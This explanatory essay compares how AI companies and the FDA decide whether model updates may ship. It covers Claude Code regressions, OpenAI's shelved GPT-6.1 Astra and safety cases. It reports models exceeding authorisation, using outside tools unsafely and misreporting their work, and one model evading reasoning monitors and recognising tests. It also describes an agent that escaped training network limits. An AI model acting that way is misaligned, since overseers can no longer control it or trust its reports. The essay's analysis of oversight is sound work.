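A critic in ISPR's *Perils of presence* argued that OpenAI should have given its experts' judgement more weight than the crowd's. The experts were right this time, but one case doesn't show how reliable such impressions are. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. About three quarters of the updates that worry them would be good. Blocking every worrying update would therefore hold back many good ones, but a few days of targeted testing would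 be worthwhile. For example, OpenAI could have given the old and new versions of the model a set of foolish plans and counted how often each version praised them.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the software, settings and instructions around the models.

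| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The Decoder gives matching dates for the first change and for the final fix, though it relied on Anthropic's account.

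At high reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default. It misjudged how much the lost capability mattered to users. People could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days of complaints. More test tasks would have measured the loss more precisely but would not have shown how users weighed quality against speed. Anthropic could have learned that by having some users try both defaults and asking which they preferred.

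Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, including why it made each edit. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic wanted to clear this reasoning once after an hour of inactivity, but a bug caused the software to clear it again on every later turn. Claude kept working, but increasingly without the reasons for its earlier actions, and it repeated itself. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster.

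The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

A test could have caught this bug without calling a model, by simulating an idle hour, sending several messages and checking that the later requests still contained the recent reasoning. Anthropic instead emphasises better code review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it covers only one known bug and doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound code.

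Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to its prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

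A loss this small is easy to miss. If the 3% drop means 3 percentage points, and the instruction breaks 6% of tasks and fixes 3%, a one-sided 5% test would need more than 600 tasks to detect the decline 80% of the time. A company that runs many different tests may also see a 3% drop in one of them by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models declined, but Anthropic did not give the number of tasks or the uncertainty. Withdrawing the instruction was still sensible, because wordier answers were a minor drawback compared with the decline, if it was real.

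User complaints were the best evidence that something had gone wrong, but they were hard to interpret because the three changes affected different users at different times. When Anthropic began investigating in early March, it could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. The symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, although that account doesn't confirm all her claims. Logs like these can reveal a change in behaviour, but separating its causes requires a comparison group.

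Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, and to add a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might trade away intelligence.

A gradual release can supply the missing comparison group if the company chooses at random who gets the new version. Suppose users normally complain about 1% of sessions and a faulty update raises this to 1.5%. With 10,000 independent sessions on each version, a one-sided test at the 5% significance level would detect the difference more than nine times in ten. But the company has to wait long enough for the fault to appear. A trial made up of short, new sessions would not have exposed the idle-session bug.

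### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also cited how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It had improved, though, on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model.

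OpenAI has described this bar only in words, without publishing a permitted failure rate or the size of the test. It is also unclear whether the bar was a fixed minimum or a comparison with the previous model. A model slightly worse than the previous one could meet a fixed minimum but fail the comparison.

A useful test would need to check both whether an agent gives up too easily and whether it oversteps its authority. For example, an agent should look for another way to open a damaged file but should stop if the only way forward is to use a colleague's password. Pairing such tasks, as *EpiSEM-Bench* pairs safe and unsafe requests, would prevent a model from passing by always continuing or always stopping.

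OpenAI had earlier released GPT-5.6 with a similar fault. It reported in the system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. GPT-6.1 Astra's decline may have been larger, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after its agents broke into outside systems that summer. OpenAI has not published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

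OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version already in public use. These tests check whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

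Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have part of the same problem, though it may be much milder. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make its good alignment scores less reassuring.

In September, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and published new results for GPT-6 Astra on the revised versions. Rerunning the older model allows a fair comparison with its successors.

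A company can release a model while restricting access to some of its abilities. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would initially offer the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers. This works when a company can separate the dangerous ability from the rest of the product. It would help much less with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, since an agent could exceed its authority during almost any task.

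### Safety cases before training continues

Withholding a model from the public doesn't prevent harm during training. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during a training run exploited a gap in network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that a monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours more. OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg reported in November that the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

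In September, OpenAI also proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

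In such a case for a training run, engineers might argue that the agent can't reach the internet, that a monitor would quickly detect it if it did, and that staff could stop the run before it caused damage. They would have to support each claim with evidence, such as attempts to break through the network barrier. The incident of 20 September disproved the first claim for that run. The monitor did detect the access, but it took two and a half hours, which is a long time when an agent can send messages in seconds.

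A safety case can therefore cover weaknesses that a pass rate leaves out. It can also combine tests with other evidence, which is useful because a test with no failures is weak evidence that rare failures won't occur. But a safety case can persuade people more than it should. For example, it might count containment and monitoring as two separate safeguards when a single network fault could both let the agent out and disable the monitor. Someone also has to judge whether the argument is good enough, because no formula can decide that. A developer that writes and approves its own case has roughly as much freedom as before, although a written argument makes its mistakes easier to find later.

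### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal system for medical devices. A maker normally needs a new FDA review before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

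The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes, which should be few and specific. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It also specifies the test, statistical method and acceptance criteria for each change. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

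Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on new scans and to add two more models of scanner. The company accepts an update only if the software detects at least 188 of 200 bleeds in scans that its developers have never used. As with the customer-service agent, that score gives 95% confidence that the true detection rate is above 90%. The plan also limits false alarms and sets separate requirements for groups such as older patients, because an overall average could hide poor results in those groups.

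If a retrained version detects 190 bleeds and meets the other requirements, the company records the results and releases the version. The company must not release a version under the plan if it detects only 187, even if doctors like it. To add tumour detection, the company would need to make a new submission even if the software scored perfectly, because the plan doesn't cover that use. It would generally also need a new submission to lower the threshold from 188.

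The law also limits gradual decline across products. Makers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA originally reviewed. This guards against the "bio-creep" that Feng and colleagues studied.

Authorising a threshold in a plan doesn't remove the problems of small or reused test sets, because the threshold is only as reliable as the test it is applied to.

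### Who sets the threshold and who can overrule it

The main difference between these systems is who can change the rule once the results are in.

| Decision | Who sets the threshold | Is it public? | Who can release a change that misses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Types of test, but no numbers | OpenAI |
| Claude Code changes | Anthropic | Types of test, but no numbers | Anthropic |
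| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | General description only | OpenAI |
| Medical device with a plan | The maker proposes it and the FDA authorises it | Usually a summary | Nobody under the plan; the maker needs FDA permission |

OpenAI publishes rules for the most serious risks in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says remains the basis for managing them. In the 2025 version, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. In May 2026, the company added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI says it will update this document as its processes and the legal requirements change. It doesn't need anyone's permission to do so the way a device maker needs the FDA's.

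OpenAI's published thresholds also work differently from a pass mark. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. This triggered stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released the model after deciding for itself whether they were sufficient.

The FDA's system is also only partly public. The agency recommends that makers publish a summary of the planned changes, tests and performance requirements, but they can keep much of the detailed protocol confidential. The important protection is that an outside body knows the full threshold before the maker sees the results.

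### Fixed rules and human judgement

Companies face strong commercial pressure to release new models. Bloomberg reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. There is no evidence that either fact affected the decision, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But outsiders shouldn't have to guess at a company's motives, and a fixed threshold would reduce that need while also preventing a team from excusing each failure.

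Yet a company can't set a threshold for a fault it hasn't thought of. Fixed rules based on the tests OpenAI had at the time would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because its results were good and only human judgement picked up the problem. The instruction to write less also passed all of Anthropic's original tests.

A change control plan could still have helped with GPT-4o, because it limits which kinds of change are allowed as well as setting the scores they must reach. A plan might have allowed OpenAI to retrain on fresher data but not to add a reward based on user ratings. The new reward would have needed a separate review, and a reviewer might have asked whether users rate flattery highly. The review would have caused delay, since an FDA review often takes months and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

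Emergencies are another reason to leave room for judgement. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within days of the launch, while the faulty version was still in use. Requiring several weeks of testing for every prompt change would have prolonged the harm.

The best compromise is to let reviewers block a change that passes the tests but not release one that fails them. Under this rule, the testers who disliked the GPT-4o update could have delayed it for further tests, and the company could not have used good user ratings to justify releasing it if it had failed a safety test. Reviewers would sometimes block good updates, so the company should record their reasons and later check how often they were right. The rule also needs a narrow emergency exception for restoring an earlier version or turning off a harmful feature. Someone outside the product team should approve any other exception,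 which should expire after a few days unless the change passes the normal tests.
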